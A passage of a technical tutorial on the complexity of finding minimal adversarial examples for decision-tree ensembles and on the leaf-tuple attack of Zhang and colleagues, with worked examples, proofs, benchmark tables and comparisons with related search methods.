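Under L1 and L2, the features share one budget, and Wang and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-complete. Their proof starts from the knapsack problem, which is to decide whether some selection of items weighs at most C and has a total value of at least D. Each item gets its own feature and its own stump. For L1, crossing the stump's threshold takes a move equal to the item's weight and raises the score by the item's value. The other leaf values are set so that the score turns positive once the total value of the crossed items reaches D. Finding an adversarial example within the budget then means solving the knapsack problem. For L2, the moves are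 the square roots of the weights, so their squares add up to the total weight. With whole-number weights, a budget of C + ½ leaves room for the tiny extra step past each open edge.

This hardness depends on fine distinctions between distances. Wang and colleagues round the distances to multiples of a fixed step and fill in a table of the lowest score the attacker can force with the first j features and each possible budget. Rounding in the safe direction gives a lower bound on r* in polynomial time for a fixed precision. If the features are whole numbers in a small range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255, the possible L1 distances are already limited, and the same kind of table can give an exact answer.

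### The bound for general ensembles

For K trees with at most n leaves each, Chen and colleagues give an exact algorithm with a running time of

min{ O(n^K), O((2Kn)^d) }

The n^K term is the number of leaf tuples. The other term comes from counting regions of the input space. The ensemble has at most Kn boxes, and each has two ends along each feature. These ends divide each feature's axis into about 2Kn intervals and the whole space into about (2Kn)^d cells. All inputs in one cell reach the same leaves, so there cannot be more valid tuples than cells. In the example, the thresholds 3 and 6 on a and 4 and 5 on b make a 3 × 3 grid of nine cells. The two cells with a ≤ 3 and b ≤ 5 belong to the same tuple, so there are again eight valid tuples.

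The bound is polynomial in n if the number of trees is fixed, and polynomial in K and n if the number of features is fixed. Whether a computer can check every tuple still depends on the size of the model. One breast-cancer model that Chen and colleagues tested has 4 trees of depth 6, so it has at most 64⁴ tuples, or about 17 million, which a computer can check. Their model for HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, has 300 trees of depth 8 and only 28 features. For this model, the (2Kn)^d term is much smaller than the other term in the bound, but it is still about 10^145.

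### Why the general problem is NP-complete

Kantchelian and colleagues prove hardness by translating 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem, into a tree ensemble. A 3-SAT formula consists of clauses such as "u or not v or w", each with three true-or-false variables or their negations. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of values makes every clause true.

The translation uses one feature for each variable, and a value above 0.5 stands for "true". Each clause becomes a tree. For a formula with 13 clauses, the tree for "u or not v or w" is:

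```
u > 0.5?
├─ yes: +1
└─ no:  v > 0.5?
        ├─ no:  +1
        └─ yes: w > 0.5?
                ├─ yes: +1
                └─ no:  −13
```

The clause is false only on the path where u is false, v is true and w is false. That path ends in −13, and all the others end in +1. If an assignment satisfies all 13 clauses, the score is +13. If even one clause is false, the score is at most 12 − 13 = −1. A positive score is therefore possible exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast method for finding positive scores in any ensemble would also solve 3-SAT quickly. The problem is also in NP, since anyone can check a proposed input by running the ensemble on it.

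This proof doesn't involve distance, because finding any input with a positive score is already hard. In practice, an attacker often has an adversarial example to start from, such as a training record of the other class, but finding the nearest one can still be hard. Suppose we add a new feature to the ensemble in the proof, and a stump that makes the score positive whenever this feature exceeds some very large value. Finding a distant adversarial example is now trivial, but deciding whether a nearer one exists still requires solving the formula.

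The trees in the proof have three levels of tests, but two levels are enough. An ensemble of two-level trees can count how many two-variable clauses an assignment satisfies, and deciding whether that count can reach a given target is also NP-complete. The following table shows how hard it is to decide whether an adversarial example exists within a given distance.

| Model | L∞ | L0 | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
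| One tree | linear in the number of leaves | linear | linear |
| Boosted stumps | O(T log T) | O(T + d log d) | NP-complete |
| Several trees of depth 2 or more | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

NP-completeness describes only the worst case. People don't train ensembles to encode logic formulas, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the models produced by ordinary boosting or random forests may be easy to attack in practice.

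### Does exact search require exponential time?

Zhang and colleagues write that computing the exact solution in general "requires exponential time", but NP-completeness doesn't imply this. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm exists, but an algorithm could still run in time that grows faster than any polynomial and slower than an exponential, such as 2^√d for d features.

The stronger claim assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), the conjecture that, for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables. Since the clause trees use one feature per variable, no exact attack can run in 2^o(d) time if ETH is true, where o(d) means that the exponent grows more slowly than the number of features d.

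AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October 2026. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input, together with a computer-checked proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for n variables and m clauses as

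(n + m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. This removes the argument that exact attacks on tree ensembles must take exponential time, but it doesn't prove that they can be faster. Kantchelian and colleagues translate formulas into ensembles, whereas using the new algorithm for attacks would require translating ensembles into formulas. Adding up leaf values with logical clauses takes many extra variables, and Fortnow notes that such variables cancel the gain for other NP-complete problems, Subset Sum and Traveling Salesman.

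The NP-completeness proofs do not depend on ETH, so they still hold, and whether P equals NP is still open. Stated accurately, the older claim is that no polynomial-time algorithm can find r* for every tree ensemble unless P = NP. OpenAI's algorithm also does not help with formulas of realistic size. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

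## The leaf-tuple attack, step by step

An attacker without enough compute for an exact search can still look for a good upper bound on r*. The leaf-tuple attack (LT-Attack) of Zhang and colleagues starts from any adversarial example, however distant, and moves towards the victim input in small steps. Each step replaces one leaf of the current tuple with another leaf of the same tree. The new tuple must still be adversarial and must be nearer to the victim input.

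The Hamming distance between two tuples is the number of trees in which their leaves differ. The tuples (2, 4, 7) and (1, 4, 7) differ only in tree 1, so their Hamming distance is 1. It does not measure how far either tuple is from the victim input, which depends on the norm. The neighbours of a tuple are the valid tuples at Hamming distance 1 from it.

### The algorithm

In plain pseudocode, the attack is:

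```
given: the trees, the victim input x0, an adversarial example x

C ← the leaf tuple that x reaches
r ← distance from x0 to the box of C

repeat
    candidates ← empty list
    for each bounding tree t of C
        R ← intersection of the boxes of C's leaves in all trees except t
        for each other leaf i of tree t whose box overlaps R
            D ← C with leaf i in tree t
            if D is adversarial, add D to candidates
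    if no candidate is nearer to x0 than r
        return C and r
    C ← the candidate nearest to x0
    r ← distance from x0 to the box of C
```

To find the bounding trees, the attack takes the point in the current box nearest to the victim input. A tree is a bounding tree if this point lies on an edge of the tree's own leaf box. These trees stop the adversarial example from moving closer to the input.

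Every round reduces r, and there are finitely many tuples, so the loop must end. The attacker can also stop it at any time, because the current tuple is always adversarial and r is therefore an upper bound on r*.

### A run on the example ensemble

Suppose the attack on the victim input (1, 3) starts from (8, 8) and skips the binary search that normally comes first. The point (8, 8) reaches leaves 2, 4 and 7 and has a score of +8. Its L1 distance from the victim input is 12, but its box, a > 6 and b > 5, extends down to the corner (6, 5), so the tuple is only 7 away.

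| Current tuple | L1 distance | Nearest point | Bounding trees | Neighbours examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 7) | 7 | (6, 5) | 1 and 2 | (1, 4, 7): score +4, distance 4; (2, 3, 7): score +5, distance 6 |
| (1, 4, 7) | 4 | (3, 5) | 2 and 3 | (1, 3, 7): score +1, distance 3; (1, 4, 5): score +1, distance 2 |
| (1, 4, 5) | 2 | (1, 5) | 2 | (1, 3, 5): score −2 |

At (2, 4, 7), tree 1 requires a > 6 and tree 2 requires b > 5. Replacing leaf 2 with leaf 1 lets a fall from 6 to 3, the lower bound set by leaf 7's box. Replacing leaf 4 with leaf 3 would only let b fall from 5 to 4. The attack chooses the larger gain and moves to (1, 4, 7).

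Tree 3's leaf now keeps a from moving closer to the victim's value, and tree 2's leaf still does the same for b. Changing either leaf gives an adversarial tuple, and the one nearer to the victim is (1, 4, 5). Leaf 5 allows any value of a up to 3, so a returns to the victim's value of 1.

Only tree 2 is left as a bounding tree. Switching to its other leaf gives the victim's own tuple, which has the original class, so the attack stops at a distance of 2, equal to r*. The score fell from +8 to +4 to +1 along the way, but the attacker needs only a positive score. Other starting points can end at a larger distance.

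### Why only bounding trees matter

The attack looks for nearer neighbours only in the bounding trees. Zhang and colleagues prove that it still misses none (their Theorem 2). Let C be the current tuple and D any valid tuple nearer to the victim input. Let x and y be the points nearest to that input in C's box and D's box, respectively.

1. In at least one feature j, y is closer to the victim input than x is. Otherwise y would be at least as far away in every feature, and its total distance could not be smaller.
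2. The victim's value x0_j must lie outside C's interval for feature j, because otherwise x_j would equal x0_j and nothing could be closer. Clipping has therefore put x_j at the end of the interval that faces the victim. Suppose this is the lower end, l_j. The argument for the upper end is the same.
3. The limit l_j is the largest of the K lower limits, so it comes from the leaf of some tree t. The point x lies on an edge of that leaf's box, which makes t a bounding tree.
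4. The value y_j is below l_j. Inputs in D's box close to y are therefore outside the box of C's leaf in tree t, so D must have a different leaf there.

If D is a neighbour of C, it differs from C in only one tree, which must be t. Every nearer neighbour therefore comes from a change in a bounding tree.

In the example, tree 1 requires a ≤ 6 at the tuple (1, 4, 7), but the nearest point has a = 3, so this limit doesn't affect which point is nearest. Switching tree 1 back to leaf 2 would push a above 6 and increase the distance to 7. The attack skips this change without computing anything.

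The converse of the theorem is false. Changing the leaf in a bounding tree can increase the distance from the victim input if the new leaf forces another feature to move further, so the algorithm still has to compare distances.

Step 1 of the proof requires only a distance that cannot shrink unless some feature gets closer, so the argument also works if the attacker gives each feature its own weight in the distance. Zhang and colleagues test L1, L2 and L∞, and note that the attack can use other distance measures.

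### Making each step cheap

For every bounding tree t, the algorithm needs the region R where the boxes of the other K − 1 leaves intersect. Computing R from scratch means going through all K − 1 boxes. The attack avoids this by keeping two sorted lists for each feature, one of the current leaves' lower limits and one of their upper limits.

At (2, 4, 7), the lists of lower limits are:

- for a: 6 (tree 1), 3 (tree 3)
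- for b: 5 (tree 2), 4 (tree 3).

The first entry of each list gives an edge of the combined box and the tree that sets it. To find R for tree 1, the attack skips that tree's entry, and the lower limit on a drops to 3. So R is the region a > 3 and b > 5.

The attack then walks down tree 1 from the root and enters only the branches that overlap R. Every leaf it reaches gives a valid tuple, so it doesn't have to run the ensemble to check.

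The score takes one subtraction and one addition:

new score = old score − value of the old leaf + value of the new leaf

The first move of the example gives 8 − 2 + (−2) = 4, and the second gives 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. The distance is almost as easy to update, because only features restricted by the old leaf or the new leaf can change. In the first move, the contribution of feature a falls from 5 to 2, so the L1 distance becomes 7 − 5 + 2 = 4.

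Zhang and colleagues give the following costs for K trees of depth l and d features.

| Operation | Cost |
|---|---|
| Build the sorted lists, once per run | O(K l log K) |
| Find the bounding trees | O(d log K) |
| Take one tree out of the lists | O(l log K) |
| List the neighbours in one tree | O(2^l) at worst |
| Update the score for one neighbour | O(1) |
| Update the distance for one neighbour | O(l) |

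The sorted lists save a lot of work on a large model. With 400 trees of depth 8, the current leaves have up to 3,200 edges in total. Scanning all of them for each of 125 bounding trees would take about 400,000 operations per step. Removing those 125 trees from the sorted lists takes about 8,600, ignoring constant factors.

### How many tuples a step examines

A bounding tree of depth 8 can have 256 leaves, and so up to 255 neighbours to examine. It usually has far fewer, because the region R is small and most of the tree's thresholds lie outside it. Zhang and colleagues prove that a tree of depth l with k thresholds inside R contributes at most 2^min(k, l) − 1 neighbours.

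This bound is loose because the walk down the tree gains an extra leaf only at a node where it has to enter both branches. If the k thresholds belong to k different nodes, there are at most k neighbours. For tree 3 at the tuple (1, 4, 7), R is the region a ≤ 6 and b > 5. The threshold a = 3 cuts this region but b = 4 does not, so the only neighbour is (1, 4, 5).

The next table gives averages over 500 test inputs for boosted models. Zhang and colleagues measured them without the random noise that the full attack adds to escape dead ends. Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, covtype contains forest survey records, and ijcnn contains data from a neural-network competition. "MNIST 2 or 6" is a model that distinguishes only the digits 2 and 6.

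| Dataset | Features | Trees | Depth | Bounding trees | Tuples per step | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 6 | 3.2 | 9.2 | 2.1 |
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 5 | 6.1 | 10.6 | 6.3 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 60 | 8 | 7.4 | 17.8 | 26.5 |
| Covtype | 54 | 160 | 8 | 30.8 | 39.2 | 36.7 |
| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 8 | 37.0 | 129.7 | 100.7 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 8 | 13.5 | 24.0 | 107.1 |
| MNIST | 784 | 400 | 8 | 124.7 | 367.9 | 159.4 |
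| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 400 | 8 | 149.1 | 717.4 | 236.8 |
| MNIST 2 or 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 4 | 374.2 | 256.5 | 121.7 |

On MNIST, a run examines about 59,000 tuples (368 × 159) out of as many as 256^400. Zhang and colleagues compare the work in one step to running the model on a single input.

The number of tuples a step examines depends more on the number of features than on the number of trees. HIGGS has 300 trees but only 28 features, and a step examines 24 tuples. If all thresholds are different, each feature can stop at only one edge, so there are no more bounding trees than features. Features that have already returned to the victim's value usually need no bounding tree.

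The model for the digits 2 and 6 has more bounding trees than tuples per step, for two reasons. Pixel values repeat, so two trees can share an edge, and removing only one of them opens up no space. With distinct thresholds, every bounding tree would have at least one neighbour, because removing its edge would always open up some space. The attack also ends some steps before it has examined every bounding tree.

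### Larger and smaller neighbourhoods

The neighbourhood determines how fast the attack runs and how easily it gets stuck. Zhang and colleagues compared theirs with the two searches mentioned earlier, one that tries every leaf and one that changes a single feature at a time.

For each leaf, the every-leaf search takes the current adversarial example and changes only the features that lie outside that leaf's box, setting each to the permitted value nearest the victim's. These changes can also move the example to different leaves in other trees, so the search must run the whole ensemble to find the new tuple. With K trees of depth l, one step takes O(K · 2^l · K l) time, or up to 330 million node tests for 400 trees of depth 8.

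In return, the search can make moves that the leaf-tuple attack can't. For example, aiming for leaf 5 from (2, 4, 7) sets a to 1. This also changes the leaf reached in tree 1, so the search gets to (1, 4, 5) in one step. The leaf-tuple attack needs two steps because the tuple (2, 4, 5) is invalid.

The one-feature search moves the example just outside its current box, in either direction along one feature. This gives at most 2d neighbours for d features, but the search can get stuck. Suppose a tree divides the plane into four quadrants at a = 3 and b = 4, the current example is in the upper right, and the victim input is further down and to the left. Lowering only a leads to the upper left, and lowering only b leads to the lower right. If neither gives an adversarial example, the search stops. The leaf-tuple attack can swap the upper-right leaf for the lower-left one directly, provided that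 the new leaf overlaps the region shared by the other trees' current leaves.

When the thresholds are distinct, the leaf-tuple neighbourhood contains every move of the one-feature search and is contained in the every-leaf neighbourhood. The following table shows the average L2 distance over 500 test inputs and the time per input for boosted trees, with the random noise switched off.

| Dataset | Every leaf | One feature | Leaf-tuple attack |
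|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.081 in 2.37 s | 0.229 in 0.069 s | 0.108 in 0.105 s |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.080 in 3.93 s | 0.181 in 0.061 s | 0.096 in 0.224 s |
| HIGGS | 0.008 in 3.17 s | 0.011 in 0.023 s | 0.009 in 0.031 s |

On MNIST, the leaf-tuple attack takes about 50% longer than the one-feature search and more than halves the distance. Trying every leaf reduces the distance by another quarter, but takes about 23 times as long. On HIGGS, all three methods find similar distances, so the extra time helps little.

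The attacker could also allow two leaves to change in one step. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues called the neighbourhood's size the biggest variable in the approach, because it trades efficiency against optimality. The proof of Theorem 2 applies to any nearer tuple, so at least one of the two changes would have to be in a bounding tree, but the other could be in any tree. If 125 of the 400 trees are bounding trees, the attacker would have about 42,000 pairs of trees to consider at each step, before choosing any leaves.

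### Choosing the starting points

To find a first adversarial example, the attack adds noise from a standard normal distribution to each feature of the victim input, redrawing the noise until the model predicts a different class. A binary search along the line between this point and the victim input then finds a closer point that is still adversarial. The attack repeats this process 20 times, runs the greedy search from each starting point, and keeps the adversarial example closest to the victim input.

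The features in these tests range from 0 to 1, so a standard deviation of 1 is large, and many starting points would be far outside that range without the binary search. But the binary search looks only along one line, so it can lead to a worse part of the space. In the example, it would move (8, 8) to a point just past (3, 4.43). That point is in the tuple (1, 3, 7), where the greedy search gets stuck at a distance of 3.

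Pigmans (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Attacks on Decision Tree Ensembles*, tested how much the starting points matter on nine boosted models, with 100 victim inputs for each. The average distance kept falling as the number of starts rose from 2 to 100, or to 50 for the three image models, except on the breast-cancer model, where the attack reached the exact minimum.

Pigmans then ran the attack from 1,000 starting points for each victim and compared the results with an exact solver under L∞. For most MNIST victims, none of the 1,000 runs found the minimum. Every dataset also contained victims for which all or nearly all runs succeeded. A fixed number of starting points therefore wastes time on easy victims and is too small for hard ones, but there is no known way to tell in advance which victims are hard.

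Drawing the starting points closer to the victim input, with a standard deviation of 0.2, sharply lowered the average distance on the breast-cancer and MNIST models. But Pigmans found that the attack had failed to find any starting point for more than a tenth of the victims. These tended to be the ones with a large minimal perturbation, so leaving them out lowered the average. On the victims that every version could attack, the narrow distribution did slightly worse on breast cancer and clearly worse on MNIST. An average distance is therefore hard to interpret without the success rate.

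Drawing each feature's change from two narrow clusters on either side of zero improved the results for the first 100 ijcnn victims but not for the next 100.

### Repeated thresholds

The proof of Theorem 2 still holds when trees share a threshold, but the search can then have no valid tuple to move to. Suppose the example ensemble had a fourth tree that, like tree 1, tested whether a ≤ 6. For an input with a > 6, removing tree 1 would still leave tree 4's boundary at a = 6. Crossing that boundary changes the input's leaf in both trees, so no valid tuple differs from the current one in just one of them.

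Trees often share thresholds in image models, whose features have only 256 possible values before scaling. Zhang and colleagues therefore allow several trees, rather than only one, to change in one step if they all change at the same threshold.

### Ties and early stopping

Ties are common under L1 and especially under L∞, and the three nearest adversarial tuples in the example are tied. The attack breaks ties by L2 distance, which puts (1, 4, 5) first. This favours tuples in which the other features have also moved closer, even if the largest change stays the same.

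Early in a run, the attack often doesn't need to find the best neighbour. It sorts the features by how far their current values are from the victim's and starts with the largest difference. If the bounding tree for that feature gives a nearer adversarial tuple, the attack accepts it and skips the other trees. At (2, 4, 7), it would start with feature a, which is 5 away from the victim's value, and find (1, 4, 7) without examining tree 2.

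The shortcut can also pick the wrong move. At (1, 4, 7), both features are 2 away. If the attack starts with b, it accepts (1, 3, 7), at an L1 distance of 3, and misses (1, 4, 5), at a distance of 2.

### Several classes

The boosted MNIST model in these tests has 200 trees for each of the ten classes. A run uses only the trees for two classes, the victim's and the starting example's, so the table of neighbourhood sizes lists the model as having 400 trees. The search keeps the total for the starting example's class above the total for the victim's class. A third class may score higher than both, but the input is still adversarial because the victim's class does not have the highest total.

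Since the starting example determines the rival class, a single run can miss a nearer adversarial example in another class. The 20 random starts reduce this risk if they land in different classes, but they are not guaranteed to cover every class.

### Escaping dead ends with random noise

When no neighbour is nearer, the attack makes random changes to its current example. Each feature has a 10% chance of moving to a nearby value drawn from a normal distribution. The attack tries this up to 300 times, and if a trial gives a nearer adversarial example, the greedy search resumes from there. These random changes can change many leaves at once, so they can reach tuples outside the neighbourhood.

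The noise improves the attack considerably on images. In the L2 tests by Zhang and colleagues, adding it lowered the average distance on MNIST from 0.108 to 0.072 and raised the time per input from 0.105 to 0.243 seconds. On Fashion-MNIST the distance fell from 0.096 to 0.073. Both distances are smaller than those from the every-leaf search without noise, and the attack took about a tenth as long. On HIGGS, where the attack was already close to the every-leaf result, the noise lowered the distance only from 0.009 to 0.008.

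## What the greedy search guarantees and where it gets stuck

When the leaf-tuple attack stops, no adversarial tuple that differs from the final one in a single leaf is closer to the victim input. Zhang and colleagues prove that the final tuple is also better than some tuples that differ from it in many leaves, even though the search never examined them.

### What the theorem covers

Let C be the final tuple, and let S be the set of leaves in C and in every one-leaf neighbour of C that is nearer to the victim input, whether or not that neighbour is adversarial. By Theorem 3, C is the nearest adversarial tuple among all valid combinations of leaves in S. If 30 trees each contribute one new leaf, there are 2^30 combinations, or about a billion, and the theorem covers every valid one.

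None of the nearer neighbours can be adversarial, because the search would have moved to any that was. The theorem therefore implies that combining these leaf changes also fails if each one fails alone.

The proof relies on the score being a sum. Suppose the victim input has a negative score and some other combination D of the collected leaves is adversarial.

1. For each tree in which C and D have different leaves, subtract the value of C's leaf from the value of D's leaf. Adding these differences to the score of C gives the score of D.
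2. Among these changed trees, choose the one with the largest difference. Let C₁ be the tuple C with only this tree's leaf replaced.
3. If the difference is zero or positive, C₁ scores at least as much as C, so its score is positive.
4. If the difference is negative, so are all the others. C₁ includes only one of these losses, so it scores at least as much as D, which is also positive.
5. C₁ is therefore adversarial. Its new leaf came from one of the nearer neighbours, and that neighbour is C₁ itself. The search would have moved there instead of stopping, so D cannot exist.

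For example, suppose C has a score of +1 and two nearer neighbours change it by −2 and −3. Each change alone makes the score negative, and both together bring it down to −4.

Step 2 of the published proof has a small gap because it allows a choice from all K trees instead of only the changed ones. An unchanged tree has a difference of 0, so if every actual change lowers the score, the chosen tree can be an unchanged one. C₁ is then the same as C, and there is no contradiction. Restricting the choice to the changed trees fixes this.

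The argument also never uses D's distance from the victim input. It therefore shows that C is the only adversarial tuple the collected leaves can form, which is slightly stronger than the theorem.

So any adversarial tuple nearer to the victim input must contain a leaf from outside the collection. Swapping only that leaf into C would give a tuple that is either invalid or no nearer.

### A run that stops too early

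In the example ensemble, suppose the attack on (1, 3) starts from (8, 4.5), again without the binary search.

| Current tuple | L1 distance | Bounding trees | Neighbours examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3, 7) | 6 | 1 and 3 | (1, 3, 7): score +1, distance 3; (2, 3, 6): score −1 |
| (1, 3, 7) | 3 | 3 | (1, 3, 5): score −2; (1, 3, 6): score −5 |

The attack stops at a distance of 3, but the nearest adversarial tuple, (1, 4, 5), is at a distance of 2. Getting there means replacing leaf 3 with leaf 4 and leaf 7 with leaf 5. Neither change works as a first step:

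- Replacing leaf 3 first gives (1, 4, 7), which is adversarial but at a distance of 4.
- Replacing leaf 7 first gives (1, 3, 5), the victim's own tuple, which has the original class.

Leaf 5 brings the input closer but lowers the score by 3. Leaf 4 would offset that loss by raising the score by 3, but on its own it moves the input further away. The attack accepts only steps that reduce the distance, so it won't make the change to leaf 4.

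The theorem doesn't rule out (1, 4, 5) because leaf 4 isn't in the collection. The collected leaves are 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7, which come from (1, 3, 7) and its nearer neighbours, (1, 3, 5) and (1, 3, 6). The only neighbour that differs from (1, 3, 7) by one leaf and contains leaf 4 is (1, 4, 7), which is further away.

The size of the error depends on the norm. The same run ends 50% above r* under L1 and 12% above it under L2 (√5 instead of 2). Under L∞, both tuples are at distance 2, so the bound is exact.

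### Why the attack uses several starts

The binary search doesn't prevent this failure. In the previous section's example, it moves the start (8, 8) into the tuple (1, 3, 7), whereas the greedy search alone would have reached the optimum from (8, 8).

In this example, we can work out how often a random start succeeds. Suppose the noise has the same spread in both features and is very wide compared with the distances to the thresholds. Then the direction from the victim input to the starting point determines where the binary search ends.

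Directions in which b falls contain no adversarial examples, so the attack redraws those starts, leaving a range of 180 degrees. In 135 of these degrees, b rises at least as fast as a, and the binary search ends in the optimum, (1, 4, 5). In the other 45 degrees, the attack ends in (1, 3, 7). One start therefore finds the optimum with probability 3/4, and two starts both miss it with probability 1/16.

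In general, if one start succeeds with probability p, then n independent starts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

The 1,000-start runs by Pigmans also give an estimate of p for each victim. No victim in the breast-cancer test needed more than 50 starts on average, but some in the ijcnn and MNIST tests needed 50 to 200. For a victim that needs 100 starts on average, the default 20 find the optimum only 18% of the time, and 100 find it 63% of the time.

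The running time grows in proportion to the number of starts. Zhang and colleagues tried between 1 and 40 starts and found that a few were enough for small perturbations, though more could still improve the result. A poor start can make the result much worse. For one of Pigmans's MNIST victims, the best and worst runs differed by as much as 0.8, on features scaled from 0 to 1.

The attack can give nearly the same result on every run and still miss the optimum. Bilstra (2021), in *FATE*, repeated the leaf-tuple attack five times on 500 ijcnn victims. The released code used the same random seed on every run and so repeated the same starts, which Bilstra changed before the test. The average L∞ distance was 0.0387, with a standard deviation of only 0.0001 between repeats, but this was about 15% above the exact average of 0.0337.

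### Choosing starts less randomly

Pigmans also tried systematic starts instead of random ones. One method adds or subtracts up to 1 from every feature and uses every combination of signs. For the ten features of the breast-cancer data, this gives 1,024 starts, which did worse than 50 random ones. For the eight features of the diabetes data, it gives 256 starts, which did about as well as 50 random ones. Pigmans suggests that changing every feature may be the problem, since random starts can leave some features almost unchanged. The number of starts also doubles with each feature, so the method is impractical for datasets with many features.

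Another method gives each new victim the five nearest starts that had produced the best result for an earlier victim of the same class. On the first 100 breast-cancer victims, this did much worse than five random starts. It failed to find the optimum for 15 of the 16 difficult victims, possibly because most of the saved starts came from easy victims.

On the breast-cancer dataset, the attack did about as well with starting points collected from 100 other victims as with 50 random ones. Reusing starting points helped slightly on ijcnn and made almost no difference on MNIST. Reuse may therefore help when an attacker has many similar victims and a simple model, but it doesn't remove the difficulty on large models.

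### How far the final tuples are from the optimum

Zhang and colleagues compared the final tuples with the exact optimum from a mixed-integer program and counted the trees in which the leaves differed. They switched off the random noise for this test. In the table, "start" refers to the point between the binary search and the greedy search. The last two columns give estimates of how many leaves the attack would need to change in one step to reach the optimum.

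| Dataset | Trees | Differing leaves at start, median | Differing leaves at end, median | Estimated step size, median | Estimated step size, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diabetes | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| ijcnn | 60 | 10 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| Covtype | 160 | 23 | 9 | 6 | 65 |
| Web spam | 100 | 56 | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| HIGGS | 300 | 62 | 23 | 8 | 121 |
| MNIST | 400 | 115 | 33 | 7 | 12 |
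| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 174 | 56 | 10 | 18 |
| MNIST 2 or 6 | 1,000 | 490 | 172 | 36 | 64 |

The greedy search removes more than half of the differences on every dataset except breast cancer, where the median was already zero. But on the larger models it usually stops many leaves away from the optimum.

These counts don't measure how much larger the perturbation is than the minimum. Two tuples can differ in many leaves and still be almost equally far from the victim input. If several tuples tie for the minimum, a successful run may end at a different tuple from the solver's. Under L∞, for example, (1, 3, 7) and (1, 4, 5) differ in two leaves but are both optimal.

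The step-size estimate comes from searching for a route from the final tuple to the optimum. The procedure puts the trees whose leaves differ in random order and switches their leaves to those of the optimum. Each step starts with a change that raises the score and adds more changes until the new tuple is valid, adversarial and nearer than the tuple before the step. The steps continue until the procedure reaches the optimum. The largest number of leaves changed in one step is the neighbourhood size the route requires. The procedure tries 200 random orders and keeps the smallest size.

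In the example, the procedure must begin from (1, 3, 7) with leaf 4, because leaf 5 lowers the score. The resulting tuple is too far away, so the procedure then adds leaf 5 and reaches (1, 4, 5). The route therefore needs a step of size 2.

This estimate may be too high, because 200 orders can miss a better route and the procedure only uses leaves from the two tuples. It may also be too low, because the procedure doesn't check whether the greedy search would follow the route. The attack always moves to the nearest adversarial neighbour, which could lead to another dead end.

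For HIGGS, Zhang and colleagues suggest that about three more steps would probably reach the optimum for half of the victims, because the median number of differing leaves is 23 and the median step size is 8. This estimate is rough, since the two medians need not describe the same victims. For at least one victim, the best route found required changing 121 leaves at once.

### Changing more leaves at once

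Allowing two changes per step would solve the example, but a step size of 8 would take far more computation. With 300 trees, there are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose eight trees, before choosing any leaves. At least one of the eight must be a bounding tree, but this rules out only about two thirds of the choices when there are 14 bounding trees, which is close to the average for HIGGS. A practical version would need a way to find promising groups of trees without listing every group.

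The every-leaf search has a larger neighbourhood than the leaf-tuple attack, but it also gets stuck in the example. From a point just inside the box of (1, 3, 7), aiming for leaf 4 raises b and keeps a just above 3, which leads to (1, 4, 7). Aiming for leaf 5 lowers a and keeps b just above 4, which leads to the victim's own tuple. No single target leaf makes the search lower a and raise b in one step.

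### What random noise can reach

Random noise can make both changes at once. Each feature changes with a probability of 10%, so a trial changes both a and b with a probability of 1%. If increases and decreases are equally likely, only a quarter of those trials lower a and raise b. Over 300 trials, the chance that at least one moves both features in the right direction is about 53%. That trial must also move b past 5 without moving a too far from the victim's value.

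The noise changes features at random, regardless of which changes are needed together. If escaping requires specific changes to five features, only one trial in 100,000 changes all five. On MNIST, a trial also changes about 78 of the 784 pixels on average, and the unneeded changes can move the example further from the original input or return it to the original class. The attacker can run more trials, but each one requires running the model on a new input.

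### Replacing the greedy step

Bilstra replaces the leaf-by-leaf search with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates its best examples and keeps any improvements. The mutations use the trees' thresholds and can change several features at once. The algorithm occasionally mixes in random feature values to escape a local optimum. Bilstra reports results that are competitive with the leaf-tuple attack and better on some datasets.

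Bilstra originally ran the same mutations inside a fuzzer, a program that looks for software bugs by trying many inputs and saving those that reach new parts of the code. With the trees translated into code, the fuzzer saved inputs that reached new leaves. In an early version tested on ijcnn, the average L∞ distance was 0.194 with this rule and 0.059 without it. With better mutations, the rule made little difference (0.052 with it and 0.054 without). Visiting more leaves is therefore not a good goal in itself, since many leaves are far from the victim input.

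Other alternatives come from research on counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would have changed a model's decision. *Very fast, approximate counterfactual explanations for decision forests* (2023) searches only "live" regions, which contain at least one data point. The search can't get stuck because it compares a fixed list of regions, but it can miss the nearest adversarial region. If the only adversarial data point in the example were (8, 4.5), the search would return the region of (2, 3, 7), at an L1 distance of 6. The greedy search could start there and halve the distance.

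Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, instead convert the whole ensemble into a set of boxes labelled with their predicted classes, then find the nearest box with a different label. The example ensemble needs only four boxes:

| Box | Class | L1 distance from (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 3, b ≤ 5 | negative | 0 |
| a > 3, b ≤ 4 | negative | 2 |
| a > 3, 4 < b ≤ 5 | positive | 3 |
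| b > 5 | positive | 2 |

Comparing the two positive boxes gives r* = 2. In tests on several real datasets, once the map was built, Khouna and colleagues found the exact optimum within milliseconds per query. The map is most useful when an attacker has many victims and the model divides the input space into a manageable number of boxes.

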